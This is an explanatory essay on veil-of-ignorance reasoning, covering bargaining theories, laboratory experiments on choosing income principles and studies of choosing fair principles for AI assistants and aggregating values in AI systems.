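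Muldoon requires that these bargains leave each party better off by her own standards than she would be under an alternative arrangement, and that each group's share be proportional to what it contributes. The second condition is hard to apply even to our two people. Moving from A to B raises total output from 8 to 12, but the talented person can do his demanding job only if somebody does the ordinary one. We can't say how much of the extra 4 each contributed without a theory of contribution, and people with different perspectives will probably have different theories.

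#### Bargaining power from preferences

Muldoon maintains that differences in what people value don't give anyone more bargaining power. In Scott's symposium, the philosopher Cynthia Stark objects that Rawls's example of the drummer and the violinist suggests otherwise. The drummer has the advantage merely because he doesn't mind noise, not because he is the violinist's landlord or employer.

Muldoon replies that if the drummer refuses any agreement, the violinist isn't bound by rules towards him either, and the drummer may lose his drums. This answers the example by giving the violinist a threat of his own, so threats remain part of the bargaining. Muldoon's better reply is that real people deal with many neighbours over many matters. Someone who can ignore the others about noise will need them for something else, so he has a reason to compensate them. This spreads bargaining power more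 evenly, though a rich person who can buy most of what he needs will still depend on his neighbours less than they depend on him.

Arnold Farr argues that people need to correct past injustices before they can bargain as equals. Frazer doubts that the powerful would bargain at all without some prior commitment to reciprocity. If they need such a commitment, Muldoon's contract requires more moral agreement than he claims. Frazer also worries that people can bargain away anything in this model, including basic rights, and that a society may discover its mistake too late to help the people it has harmed.

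#### Learning from other people's experiments

Muldoon expects a society to keep trying out arrangements, learning from them and bargaining again, so he does not aim for a permanent, determinate outcome. Gaus, in the same symposium, asks how people who value different things could learn from one another's experiments. Scientists exploring a common problem usually agree on what counts as a discovery, but a society that one person considers ideal may seem unjust to another.

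Muldoon answers that an experiment can produce several findings, which each person then weighs for herself. If a town tries regime D and reports payoffs of 15 and 2, Ruth and Tess both learn something, although Ruth scores the result at 2 and Tess at 8.5. But our three parties already know all the payoffs and still disagree. Experiments can settle disputes about what a regime would do, and they may lead people to reconsider their values, but this isn't guaranteed.

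Before any bargaining, Muldoon looks for points of agreement by asking which beliefs are supported by the most independent perspectives, however many people hold each one. Gaus objects that this favours intellectuals, who are good at producing new arguments for what they already believe. Muldoon's method also raises the problem we met with the four kinds of surfing, because the result depends on when two outlooks count as separate. Muldoon replies that religious sects and social movements produce new perspectives too, but he concedes that his approach will appeal less to conservatives.

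### Can Rawls bring back a single answer?

Rawls would not accept Ruth, Sam and Tess as parties to his original position. His veil hides attitudes to risk, so none of them would know her own value of w. Rawls also gives the parties no moral views about what a society owes its members. Without these differences, they are identical again and choose unanimously.

But the theorist then has to specify the attitude the parties share, by choosing a value of w or another rule that determines it. Buchak does this in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* with her principle about choosing for others.

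How much this disagreement matters depends on what we expect the original position to do. In *Rational Choice and the Original Position*, Gaus and Thrasher (2015) take literally Rawls's claim that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. On their reading, a principle is justified because certain choosers would rationally choose it under specified conditions. If rationality permits several attitudes to risk, and the description of the choosers doesn't specify one, there is no single rational choice.

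Munoz-Dardé, in *Equality & Justification*, considers it a misunderstanding to think that rational choice theory dictates Rawls's conclusion. If she is right, a Rawlsian may give moral reasons for caution, such as that a society shouldn't gamble with the lives of people who can't leave it. That argument is respectable, but a Rawlsian who makes it is siding with Ruth, and Tess can ask why her attitude was excluded before anyone had answered her.

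A Rawlsian could instead rely on public reasons, the political values that citizens share despite their different religions and philosophies. In the symposium on Muldoon's book, Gaus defends Rawls against the charge that the original position is a "view from nowhere", arguing that democratic citizens construct it by looking for a perspective they have in common. On this view, the theorist leaves out Ruth's and Tess's private attitudes because neither can expect the other to share them. But Gaus also thinks that what citizens actually share is too abstract to yield more than broad principles. He says Rawls gets more definite results by assuming a fairly egalitarian perspective that much of the public doesn't hold.

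In *Rawls's Philosophical Project* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), the philosopher Kevin Vallier traces how Rawls came to expect less agreement. A thick veil had allowed Rawls to single out one efficient distribution, but he later accepted that reasonable people disagree about justice as well as about the good life. He then argued only that they would converge on a range of liberal conceptions. Each protects certain basic liberties, gives them special priority, and gives everyone the means to use them. The difference principle is one option in this range, and a society can reasonably adopt another. Vallier concludes that Rawls gave up on finding a determinate procedure.

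All four of our regimes protect the same liberties, so only the requirement of adequate means can distinguish them. If a person needs at least 3 to make use of her liberties, D fails, and since everyone still prefers B to A, B and C remain. If 2 is enough, D passes as well. If she needs 5, only B passes, but then the argument for B depends mostly on showing that 4 is too little.

The Rawlsian could keep arguing with Tess, using reasons she can accept without sharing Ruth's caution. The strains of commitment are one such reason to reject D. If she drops D for that reason, nobody has excluded her attitude to risk in advance. But she would then want C, as Sam does, and Ruth would still want B.

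## Laboratory groups choosing income rules before learning their places

Ruth, Sam and Tess disagree because we gave them different attitudes to risk. Real people might disagree less, or about something else. Experimenters can find out by having a group choose an income rule before a random draw decides who gets which income. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey used this method to test whether people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle and whether they would choose the difference principle, as Rawls predicted. The groups did agree, but on a different principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports on 98 groups, including the earlier ones, at Florida State University and the universities of Manitoba, Maryland and Warsaw.

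### How the experiments worked

Each group had five students. A booklet introduced them to four principles:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible (a version of the difference principle).
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible, but guarantee everyone a minimum income, called the floor.
- Make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

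Anyone who chose the third or fourth principle also had to name a figure for the floor or the gap. The students took a test on their understanding of the principles. In most of the experiments, each student then practised alone by choosing a principle for each of four sets of income distributions. After each choice, she drew a slip from a bag. The slip showed which of five income classes she was in, and she earned a dollar for every $10,000 of yearly income on it.

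Then the five students had to choose one principle together. They could propose their own principles, and their discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average. They voted by secret ballot on two principles at a time, and adopted one only if all five preferred it to every other. From a set of income distributions the students had not seen, the experimenters drew one that fitted the group's principle and assigned the five members to its income classes at random. A member could earn up to $40. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters drew from the whole set instead.

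This random draw was the group's disagreement point, and it offered all five members the same prospects. A student might know that she was clever or that her parents were rich, but neither fact improved her chance of landing in the top income class, so she had no threat advantage. In 28 of the groups, members instead earned their money at a task, and they didn't know what it was when the rule was set.

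### What the groups chose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer required unanimity from 83 groups, and 76 (92 per cent) reached it. All seven failures were in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly told the students to vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. About a hundred students took part in Warsaw, so roughly a third of the groups there failed. Every group that could keep talking eventually agreed, which suggests that unanimity depends on having enough time.

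Five more groups chose an income rule by majority vote, and the experimenters imposed one on the other ten. The 81 groups that chose a rule divided as follows.

| Principle | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed floor | 63 | 78% |
| Highest average | 10 | 12% |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | 9% |
| Highest floor | 1 | 1% |

The transcripts show why the guaranteed floor was so popular. Most groups did not want anyone to go hungry or homeless, and some added that desperate poverty would lead to crime. They also thought that people who worked hard deserved to keep most of what they earned, and that a very high floor would discourage work. A floor with no ceiling let them act on all these concerns. Most saw no point in limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, because they thought a limit would only stop somebody from getting rich.

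A few groups chose different rules. In one, a student said he was judging what was best for society as "some kind of god" looking down, and he persuaded the others to choose the highest average income. One of them said, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom." Another group agreed to share everything equally because five people in a room could trust one another to work, though they said they would never choose this for a large society.

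The unanimous votes involved a good deal of compromise. Every member privately ranked the chosen principle first in only 20 of the 76 groups. The share of students who ranked the guaranteed floor first rose from 57 per cent when they first read about the principles to 70 per cent after the group's decision. The highest average gained supporters while students were practising alone, but lost them again during the discussions. So people may choose differently when they decide about a gamble alone than when they decide with four others, even when nobody knows her place in either case.

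So many students favoured the floor at the start that it is hard to tell how much the veil contributed. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that rankings barely changed in the groups on which they imposed a rule, so the discussion must have mattered. But they had no groups that discussed the principles after learning their places, so they could not test whether ignorance affected the discussion.

### How high to set the floor

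Rawls had objected to mixed principles of this kind because the parties would have no way to agree on the level of the minimum. The groups did agree on minimums, but the 61 that named a sum of money chose amounts ranging from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The average minimum was about $10,000 to $11,000 at each of the three North American universities, and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw.

The first practice problem in the booklet shows how much this matters. It offered four income distributions with lowest incomes of $6,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $13,000, and the average fell as the lowest income rose. The next table sorts the North American groups by the distribution that their floor would select from this list. (They set their floors for distributions they had not seen, so the exercise is only an illustration.)

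| Floor set by the group | Groups | Lowest income in the selected distribution | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $6,000 | 5 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| Above $6,000, up to $10,000 | 18 | $10,000 | $23,500 |
| Above $10,000, up to $12,000 | 15 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Above $12,000, up to $13,000 | 7 | $13,000 | $19,000 |
| Above $13,000 | 7 | None is high enough | – |

All 52 groups count as choosing the same principle, but five set the income floor so low that they would get the distribution with the highest average, as Harsanyi recommended. Seven set it high enough that they would get the distribution required by the difference principle.

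Likewise, agreeing on a guaranteed floor doesn't settle the choice among our four regimes, since a floor of 2 leads to D, a floor of 4 to C, and a floor of 5 to B.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that the students bargained over the floor, and describe a process of "pulling and hauling" between people with different preferences. In their statistical analysis of the floors, neither the students' family backgrounds nor the version of the experiment made a significant difference. The students had answered four questions about redistribution, such as whether relative equality of wealth is a good thing. The average of a group's answers accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the floors, and adding the location raised this to 57 per cent.

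The economists Roger Howe and John Roemer predicted in 1981 that moderately cautious people behind a veil would choose a guaranteed floor. They were right about the principle, but the students' attitudes to risk were only weakly related to the floors they chose. Ruth and Tess would therefore be a poor model of most of these disagreements. The students seem to have set self-interest aside and disagreed mainly about how to balance need against desert. This conclusion is tentative because caution was measured by what students would pay for a lottery ticket that might win $50, and someone who enjoys a small bet may still dread being poor.

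If their disagreement was disinterested, "bargaining" may not be the best word for what the students did. A student who wanted a floor of $14,000 had nothing to trade with one who wanted $8,000, since both had the same chance of needing the floor. They may have moved towards each other's views out of respect, as in Lehrer and Wagner's model of consensus. The statistics can't distinguish this from bargaining, because a group's floor would tend to follow its members' average attitude in either case.

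Wolff's dilemma applies to these students only in part. They knew their own traits, but they could still converge on a principle because those traits had no effect on their pay. Because they had kept their values, they still had the height of the floor to argue about, but the groups did not converge on it.

### Working under the rule

In the 28 groups that worked for their money, the students corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The experimenters then taxed the higher earners to bring everyone else up to the floor, and repeated this twice more. By then, each student knew whether she was paying the tax or receiving it.

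Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared 11 groups that had chosen an income floor with the 10 on which they had imposed one. Before starting work, 68 of the 105 students ranked the guaranteed floor first, and 66 did so at the end. Both taxpayers and recipients were slightly more satisfied at the end than at the start. Recipients worked harder in later rounds if their group had chosen the rule, but not if the experimenters had imposed it. The groups with an imposed rule had not discussed it either, so the discussion, rather than the vote, may have caused this difference.

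These results bear on what Rawls called the strains of commitment, since people who chose a rule before learning their places still supported it after they learned what it cost them. But it cost them only a few dollars in one session. A person who has to live on the minimum for forty years, or pay for it, may stop supporting the rule.

### Later experiments

Other researchers have repeated this kind of experiment, including Douglas Bond and Jong Chul Park, who ran theirs in Korea and the United States. Few have found much support for the difference principle. Traub and colleagues found in 2005 that 9 per cent of their subjects behaved as it requires, and Schildberg-Hörisch reported 13.7 per cent in 2010. *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes the economist James Konow, who concluded in 2003 that studies give almost no support to the difference principle or to equal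 outcomes, but show a concern for the least advantaged.

A later American experiment used the same four principles with 470 people, some from outside universities. The guaranteed floor again ranked highest, with an average rank of 1.59 (1 means first choice). The group's decision matched a participant's prior preference only 58 per cent of the time, so these groups compromised too.

When experimenters made income depend more on inheritance than on work, participants cared so much about a decent income for everyone that they came close to the difference principle. This makes sense if the students in the earlier groups set low income floors partly because they thought high earners had earned their money.

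In *Social Position and Distributive Justice*, Swope, Cadigan and colleagues used a simpler game in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. When players chose without knowing their positions, they were less averse to risk than we would expect from Rawls's account.

Bruner's experiment in *Decisions behind the veil* (2018) tested whether people's choices reveal a strict order of principles, such as Rawls's ranking of fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle. Subjects widely supported both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, but gave utilitarianism strict priority. Someone with this ranking prefers open competition for good jobs to inherited privilege if average income is the same under both, but chooses privilege if it raises the average even slightly. Rawls would choose open competition in both cases.

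#### Individual reasoning about the greater good

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, had people reason alone about dilemmas. One was the footbridge case, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, and said what they would want to happen. When they then judged the original case, they were more willing than other participants to sacrifice one person to save five.

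Huang and colleagues found similar effects for a medical dilemma, a policy on self-driving cars, and a real choice between a more effective and a less effective charity. They report that practice with probabilities, or with taking other people's perspectives in general, does not explain the results.

This is better evidence than the group experiments that the veil changes people's minds, because Huang and colleagues could compare participants who had reasoned from behind it with others who had not. But it does not help us choose between Harsanyi and Rawls. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the man is pushed, and a one-in-six chance if he isn't, so Harsanyi's party wants him pushed. Under maximin, a party has no reason to oppose the push, because the worst outcome is death either way.

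In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. They ran one study with 414 people and repeated it with 1,276. Older participants tended to oppose giving priority to the young, but they supported it after considering which policy they would want if they didn't know their own age. Their ages had apparently influenced their first answers, and the veil countered that influence, as Rawls intended.

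In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that such findings support consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by how good their outcomes are. This seems too strong, because if we ask people to imagine an equal chance of being each person affected, we have already told them to count everyone's survival equally and to ignore how it comes about. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use the man on the bridge as a brake will say that this leaves out the main moral question. If she didn't know which person she was, she might want the push for her own sake and still think that nobody has the right to do it.

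### From students to Rawls's parties

Rawls could answer that none of the students were parties in his sense, because they knew their own attitudes to risk and argued about whether the poor deserved help. They behaved more like citizens trying to be fair than like the self-interested choosers in his model.

The stakes were also too low to test Rawls's argument for maximin, which depends on outcomes that a person could hardly accept. In the first practice problem, the worst income was $6,000, which paid 60 cents. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the losses feel more serious, for example by giving students $40 and then taking some of it away. This did not change the results much, but researchers cannot make people choose the income they will live on for the rest of their lives.

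Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend their method by comparing it to physics. Nobody has produced a perfect vacuum, but we can test a theory of motion in an imperfect one and expect its predictions to improve as we remove more air. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the experiments because the veil was thin. To use it against Rawls, though, they would have to thicken the veil in stages and see how the choices changed. They varied the payoffs and even removed the word "justice" from the instructions, but in every version the students knew as much about their own characters and values. We therefore can't tell whether people who knew less would move towards the difference principle or further away from it.

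The experiments do count against the claim that a veil of ignorance leads to no definite choice. The philosopher R. M. Hare had argued that the choice facing Rawls's parties was wide open, and that they reached Rawls's conclusions only because they were copies of him. If the choice were that open for real people too, we would expect the groups to scatter across the four principles. Instead, the guaranteed floor was by far the most common choice in communist Poland, in Manitoba under a socialist government, and in the United States under Ronald Reagan.

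Nearly all the groups that chose a floor wanted to protect people from poverty without capping anyone's income. They might have agreed on neither point, so their agreement had some content. A sceptic can still fairly object that the principle was popular because it was so flexible, since each group could set the level of the floor, the question that most divided its members. The other principle with an adjustable number, the limited gap, appealed to few people, but for other reasons, so its unpopularity doesn't refute the objection.

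## Choosing a principle for an AI assistant behind a veil

The students in the income experiments chose a rule for sharing money in an imaginary society. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed using a veil of ignorance to choose the principles that AI systems should follow.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to build a principle into a machine from the question of which principle to build in. Some researchers hope to avoid the second question by having a system learn values from examples of human behaviour. But somebody still has to choose the examples, and Gabriel asks whether they should include the behaviour of people who are plainly unethical.

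### Why Gabriel turns to a veil

Gabriel doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. Even someone who found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. A company that built one moral doctrine into its AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could become a form of domination when the technology is powerful. So he looks for a fair way to choose principles that people could accept without first agreeing about morality.

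Gabriel suggests three ways to choose a principle for an AI assistant. The first is to start from values that people already share, such as human rights. But people who agree that everyone deserves protection from violence often disagree about who must provide food or health care. Similarly, guidelines for AI ethics often endorse "fairness" but differ on what it requires. The second is to add up people's differing views, for example by voting. The third is to ask what people would agree on if nobody could impose their views on the rest.

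Rawls's parties know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs, but the real people who will live with the AI keep their beliefs.

Gabriel is fairly confident that such parties would want AI to be safe, so that accidents and misuse are less likely, and would want to rule out actions that benefit nobody. He is more tentative in suggesting that they might value opportunities for human control, because they know they are people with lives of their own to lead. He also says only that they "might" oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. This concern would lead them towards helping the worst-off, and in its strong form towards requiring that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. If that requirement applied worldwide, no AI system would count as aligned until it benefited the poorest people in the world.

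He expects the parties to choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that helps run a welfare service. In 2020 he thought it was too early to know which kinds of advanced AI people would build.

Gabriel's caution seems well placed. Ruling out actions that benefit nobody is like discarding regime A when B gives both people more, and any party with ordinary aims would agree to it. Opposing large gaps means preferring B to D, a choice on which Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed. Gabriel doesn't argue against a party who would accept the gap for a higher average.

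### The harvesting game

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people would choose. Gabriel was one of the researchers. Each participant joined a group of four, and each member of the group had a field of trees to harvest. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. An AI assistant could collect extra trees for members of the group, and the participant chose one of two principles for it:

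- The prioritarian principle told it to collect trees for the players "most disadvantaged at the start of the round".
- The maximising principle told it to collect as many trees as possible. It then worked in the richer fields, where it could collect more.

The experimenters assigned the fields at random. Participants in the control group learned their field before they chose a principle, and those behind the veil learned it only afterwards. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed the bots were people.

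In our two-person society, this would be like choosing between B and D, where the prioritarian principle leads to B and the maximising principle leads to D.

Weidinger and colleagues ran five online studies with 2,508 participants, all living in the United Kingdom. They excluded people who had misunderstood the principles, leaving 2,101. The odds ratios below compare participants behind the veil with those who knew their field.

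| Study | What was different | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the prioritarian principle (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat of the first study | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants harvested the trees in a real-time game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
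| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 235 | No clear effect |

If half of a control group chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did so. The first study's figure of 9.3 is very uncertain, so the two large studies are a better guide.

Most participants behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle. This counts against Harsanyi's prediction, because the maximising principle gave the group a larger harvest, and therefore a larger expected bonus to someone equally likely to get any field.

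In the fifth study, participants still saw bar charts of what each player would get, but the veil made no clear difference to their choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words before they reason morally about a principle. Another possible explanation is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" prompts sympathy. The control groups read the same phrase, so it can't explain the veil's effect by itself, but it may have more influence on people who don't know which principle would benefit them. Whoever writes the descriptions may then affect which principle people choose for an AI.

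The result dates from 2023 and concerns a very simple assistant. In the real-time game, it followed recorded paths between the trees. None of the studies replaced the assistant with a human helper or a government, so we can't tell whether people want a different principle for an AI than for anyone else who hands out help.

### Fairness or caution

After the harvest, participants explained their choices in their own words. Raters who didn't know each participant's group marked the explanations that mentioned fairness or equality. In four of the five studies, the odds of mentioning them were clearly higher behind the veil, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. One participant, who hadn't known which field to expect, wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

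Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitude to risk. In the first study, attitude to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and political orientation explained 2.5 per cent or less. Whether participants mentioned fairness explained 51.2 per cent. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

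This comparison is somewhat biased towards fairness. Participants explained their choices after making them, and anyone who has just told an assistant to help the worst-off can easily describe that choice as fair. The questions about risk were more general, and someone who enjoys risk in most of life may still not want to end up with the emptiest field.

The fourth study also suggests that concern for other people does not fully explain the veil's effect. Participants knew that no other human would gain from the assistant's help, yet the veil still made them more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. Many still mentioned fairness, which explained 29.8 per cent of the variation, compared with 8.9 per cent for risk. They may have been applying a habit of fairness in a game where it served little purpose, or describing self-protection as fairness.

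### Whether the choices lasted

Rawls expected people to keep endorsing principles they had chosen behind the veil. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a new field after the harvest and asked which principle she would choose for another round. They were most interested in people with a selfish reason to switch, such as someone who had chosen the prioritarian principle and received help on a poor field, then moved to a rich field where she would receive none.

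In the second study, 66 per cent of such people stayed with the prioritarian principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent of the control group, who had known their field when they chose. Among people who had chosen the maximising principle and then moved from a rich field to a poor one, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the control group stayed with it.

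These figures probably overstate how much the veil strengthens a person's commitment. In the control group, everyone with a reason to switch had known from the start that her first choice would benefit her. Many of them probably both chose and switched out of self-interest. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason, so the two groups contain different sorts of people.

The extra round was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by staying with a principle. In the real-time game, the researchers had to exclude 421 of 707 people from this test because their harvests had not matched the advantage of their fields. The fourth and fifth studies found no clear difference between the groups. The results fit Rawls's expectation, but they are weak evidence that people would keep to a principle that required them to give something up every day.

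### A longer menu

Each participant was told that she alone would decide for her group and that the others would never find out who had decided. She didn't have to bargain or reach an agreement with anyone, and nobody could veto her choice.

She still had a reason to care about the result, since almost anyone would like a larger bonus. The bonus stood in for Rawls's primary goods, and the menu of two principles for his short list. With only two options, a group always has a majority for one of them if it has an odd number of members and none of them is indifferent.

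Ruth, Sam and Tess show how much the vote depends on which regimes are offered. If the choice is between B and D, Ruth and Sam choose B, though Sam only narrowly, and Tess chooses D, so B wins by two votes to one. If we add C, Sam switches to it and each regime gets one vote. So a majority for the prioritarian principle over the maximising one doesn't show that most people would choose it from a longer list.

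The income experiments suggest that they might not, since most groups choosing among four principles wanted a guaranteed floor. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles for AI, along with rules like spending equal time helping each person.

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents repeat Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, choosing from the longer menu of principles. The agents also favoured the guaranteed floor, and their choices were much more concentrated on it than the students' were. But the results depended on the model and on the language in which the researchers described the agents' personas.

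These agents are odd parties to put behind a veil, because being assigned to a poor income class doesn't make them poor. Any interest they have in the result comes from their instructions and training. The models may also have learned the expected answer from discussions of Rawls or of the original experiment. A persona's language is the sort of fact that a veil should make irrelevant.

Neuman (2026) is more hopeful in *Justice After Identity*. A language model has no class, race or childhood, but it has learned from the writing of many people who have all three. Neuman suggests that it might therefore approach impartiality by combining many points of view, whereas Rawls's parties must forget their own. He also gives less flattering explanations for a model's impartial answers. The model might be averaging its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions,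 or using the inclusive language that its developers rewarded.

To tell these apart, Neuman proposes describing invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, by their income, health and opportunities. If a model's choice changes when researchers replace the invented names with familiar ones and change nothing else, it is responding to the names. He would also compare a model that is told its place with one that isn't, and separately test a model that has an equal chance of every place. Deck and colleagues' finding about language suggests such tests are worth running.

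An even more open menu would include principles that don't concern how much each person gets. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies Rawls's whole theory to AI, including equal basic liberties. Suppose the harvesting assistant could help the worst-off player more by reading everyone's private messages. Neither of the principles on Weidinger and colleagues' menu forbids this. If someone proposed a privacy rule, the parties would have to decide whether it takes priority over a larger harvest, and they could not decide that knowing only that they want more trees.

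The same work points to a dispute about where Rawls's principles apply. Some scholars think the principles govern only institutions that can use legal force, which would exclude private companies. On that view, the parties could agree on principles for a government's benefits system but not for a company's assistant.

### When moral beliefs are at stake

The players in the harvesting game had different fields, but Gabriel's starting point was that people have different moral beliefs. Suppose a society must decide how an AI medical assistant should answer patients who ask about assisted dying. The assistant could refuse, give the facts, or give the facts and the main moral arguments. A party who doesn't know whether she is rich can still want a higher income, but it is much less clear what she should want if she doesn't know whether she considers assisted dying a right or a kind of murder.

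If a party behind the veil judges each policy by how much it will please or upset her, depending on what she turns out to believe, she has to compare an opponent's distress with a supporter's, and nothing behind the veil gives her a common scale. This approach also misrepresents the opponent, who objects because she thinks people will die wrongfully, not because the policy upsets her.

Gabriel could reply that the parties would look for a policy that people with either belief could accept, such as letting each patient choose what to hear. This works fairly well when the answer mainly affects the person who asked, but it doesn't help when one policy has to apply to everyone, as when a hospital uses AI to decide whom to treat first.

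Weidinger and colleagues consider it encouraging that participants' politics hardly affected their choices. But few people have political convictions about collecting trees, so we can infer little from the finding about topics on which people do have them.

#### Fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that two common standards for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several people are involved. For example, an assistant that manages a landlord's flats can be honest and very helpful to him, but these standards don't settle how it should weigh a tenant's interests against his.

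They also think that both views are justified in the wrong way, because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects. They would align AI with whatever principles come out of a fair process, which they argue can be justified to people with different beliefs and can cover more situations. On this view, the landlord's tenants could object that nobody chose the assistant's principles fairly, even if it did exactly what he intended.

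On this account, the veil only has to be a process that people can accept as fair, even if it doesn't reveal the true principles of justice. But people also disagree about whether it is fair. Someone who thinks that religious law should govern medicine may see no reason to choose as if she didn't believe it. Gabriel and Keeling can answer that she would object if other people imposed their doctrines on her. This is a good answer if she accepts that she owes others the same consideration, but accepting that is already a moral commitment.

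Calling for a fair process also leaves open who should take part. Constitutional AI is a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that experts could write the list from moral theory, or everyone affected could help decide it. A veil is compatible with either approach, since one philosopher or a whole population could try to reason from behind it.

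*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk responding to Gabriel's 2020 proposal, raises a different problem, which is that some people have stronger claims than others. Following the philosopher John Broome, the speaker argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends adding some randomness to algorithms' decisions.

Suppose an AI system has to assign one place in a treatment programme. The treatment would give Nina 10 more years of life and Omar 5. If we measure the strength of their claims by these years, a proportional lottery gives Nina a two-thirds chance and Omar one-third.

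A party who has an equal chance of being either patient and wants to maximize expected extra years would reject this lottery. The party expects 5 extra years if Nina always gets the place, but only about 4.2 under the lottery. A party who wants to maximize the lower of the two patients' expectations would give Omar the two-thirds chance, so that each patient expects about 3.3 extra years. Neither rule therefore leads a party behind the veil to choose a proportional lottery.

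A defender of the veil could say that Nina should get the place because a lottery wastes years of life. That is reasonable for one decision, but it is harder to accept if every hospital uses the same system and people like Omar never get a place anywhere.

### People who are not at the table

Everyone affected by the harvesting assistant had one of the four fields, so a party behind the veil could consider every position she might occupy. Real AI systems also affect people who never use them. Suppose that under regime B the assistant takes water from a third person who has no field, leaving her with 1 instead of the 4 she has under the other regimes. A maximin party who might be this third person would no longer choose B. But if the theorist describes only the two people with fields, the party will still choose B, and reasoning more carefully behind the veil won't correct the mistake.

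An advantage of hypothetical agreement is that it can include people who would have no influence over a real one. Gabriel's strong principle, for example, would give priority to the world's worst-off people whether or not they could take part in a vote. The participants in the experiments were a much narrower group. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers call their study "only a part of the puzzle" and say they would like it repeated in other regions and cultures.

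Some critics doubt that imagining people who are absent is enough. Neuman describes the objection that someone told to forget her race may also have to forget what racism does to people. Rawls's parties know general facts about society, so they could know about racism, but only if whoever supplies those facts understands it. Neuman also warns against asking a model to play the part of an affected community. Such a model might help officials notice an objection they overlooked, but it can't replace consulting the community's members, who have a right to be heard.

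*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, in which software trained on past arrests helps to direct the police. The communities it affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a continuing problem of governance, and that affected communities need ways to contest and change decisions about AI. Choosing a principle once behind a veil doesn't give these communities a way to contest or change later decisions.

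Schuster and Kilov (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*. They would worry less about how people take part in training AI and more about how those it affects can hold it to account. Their model is the public health official, whose decisions we can accept even when we disagree with them, because democratic institutions oversee her indirectly and she can give reasons that people can challenge.

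Gabriel could accept most of this. A party behind the veil who knows that AI systems make mistakes would want a right of appeal, in case she turns out to need it. But real people would still have to use that right, because parties choosing in advance can't foresee every mistake.

Future people can't appeal at all. In the real-time version of the game, the trees grew back after five seconds, so nobody had to leave any for later players. If an AI could use up something that doesn't grow back, Rawls's parties, who know they are contemporaries, would again be tempted to keep everything for themselves. In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) say later generations create profound difficulties for this kind of theory, but they propose a way to solve them.

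## Combining many people's values in an AI system

When a company trains an AI system on the judgments of thousands of people, many of those judgments conflict, and the company has to combine them into one objective. The formula for combining them is called an aggregation rule. The company may choose this rule deliberately or get one as a side effect of the training method.

Combining many people's values in an AI system corresponds loosely to the original position. The people who give the judgments, or the groups they belong to, are the parties, and the aggregation rule takes the place of the agreement. The veil becomes a property of the rule: the result doesn't depend on who holds which view, so two people could trade views without changing it.

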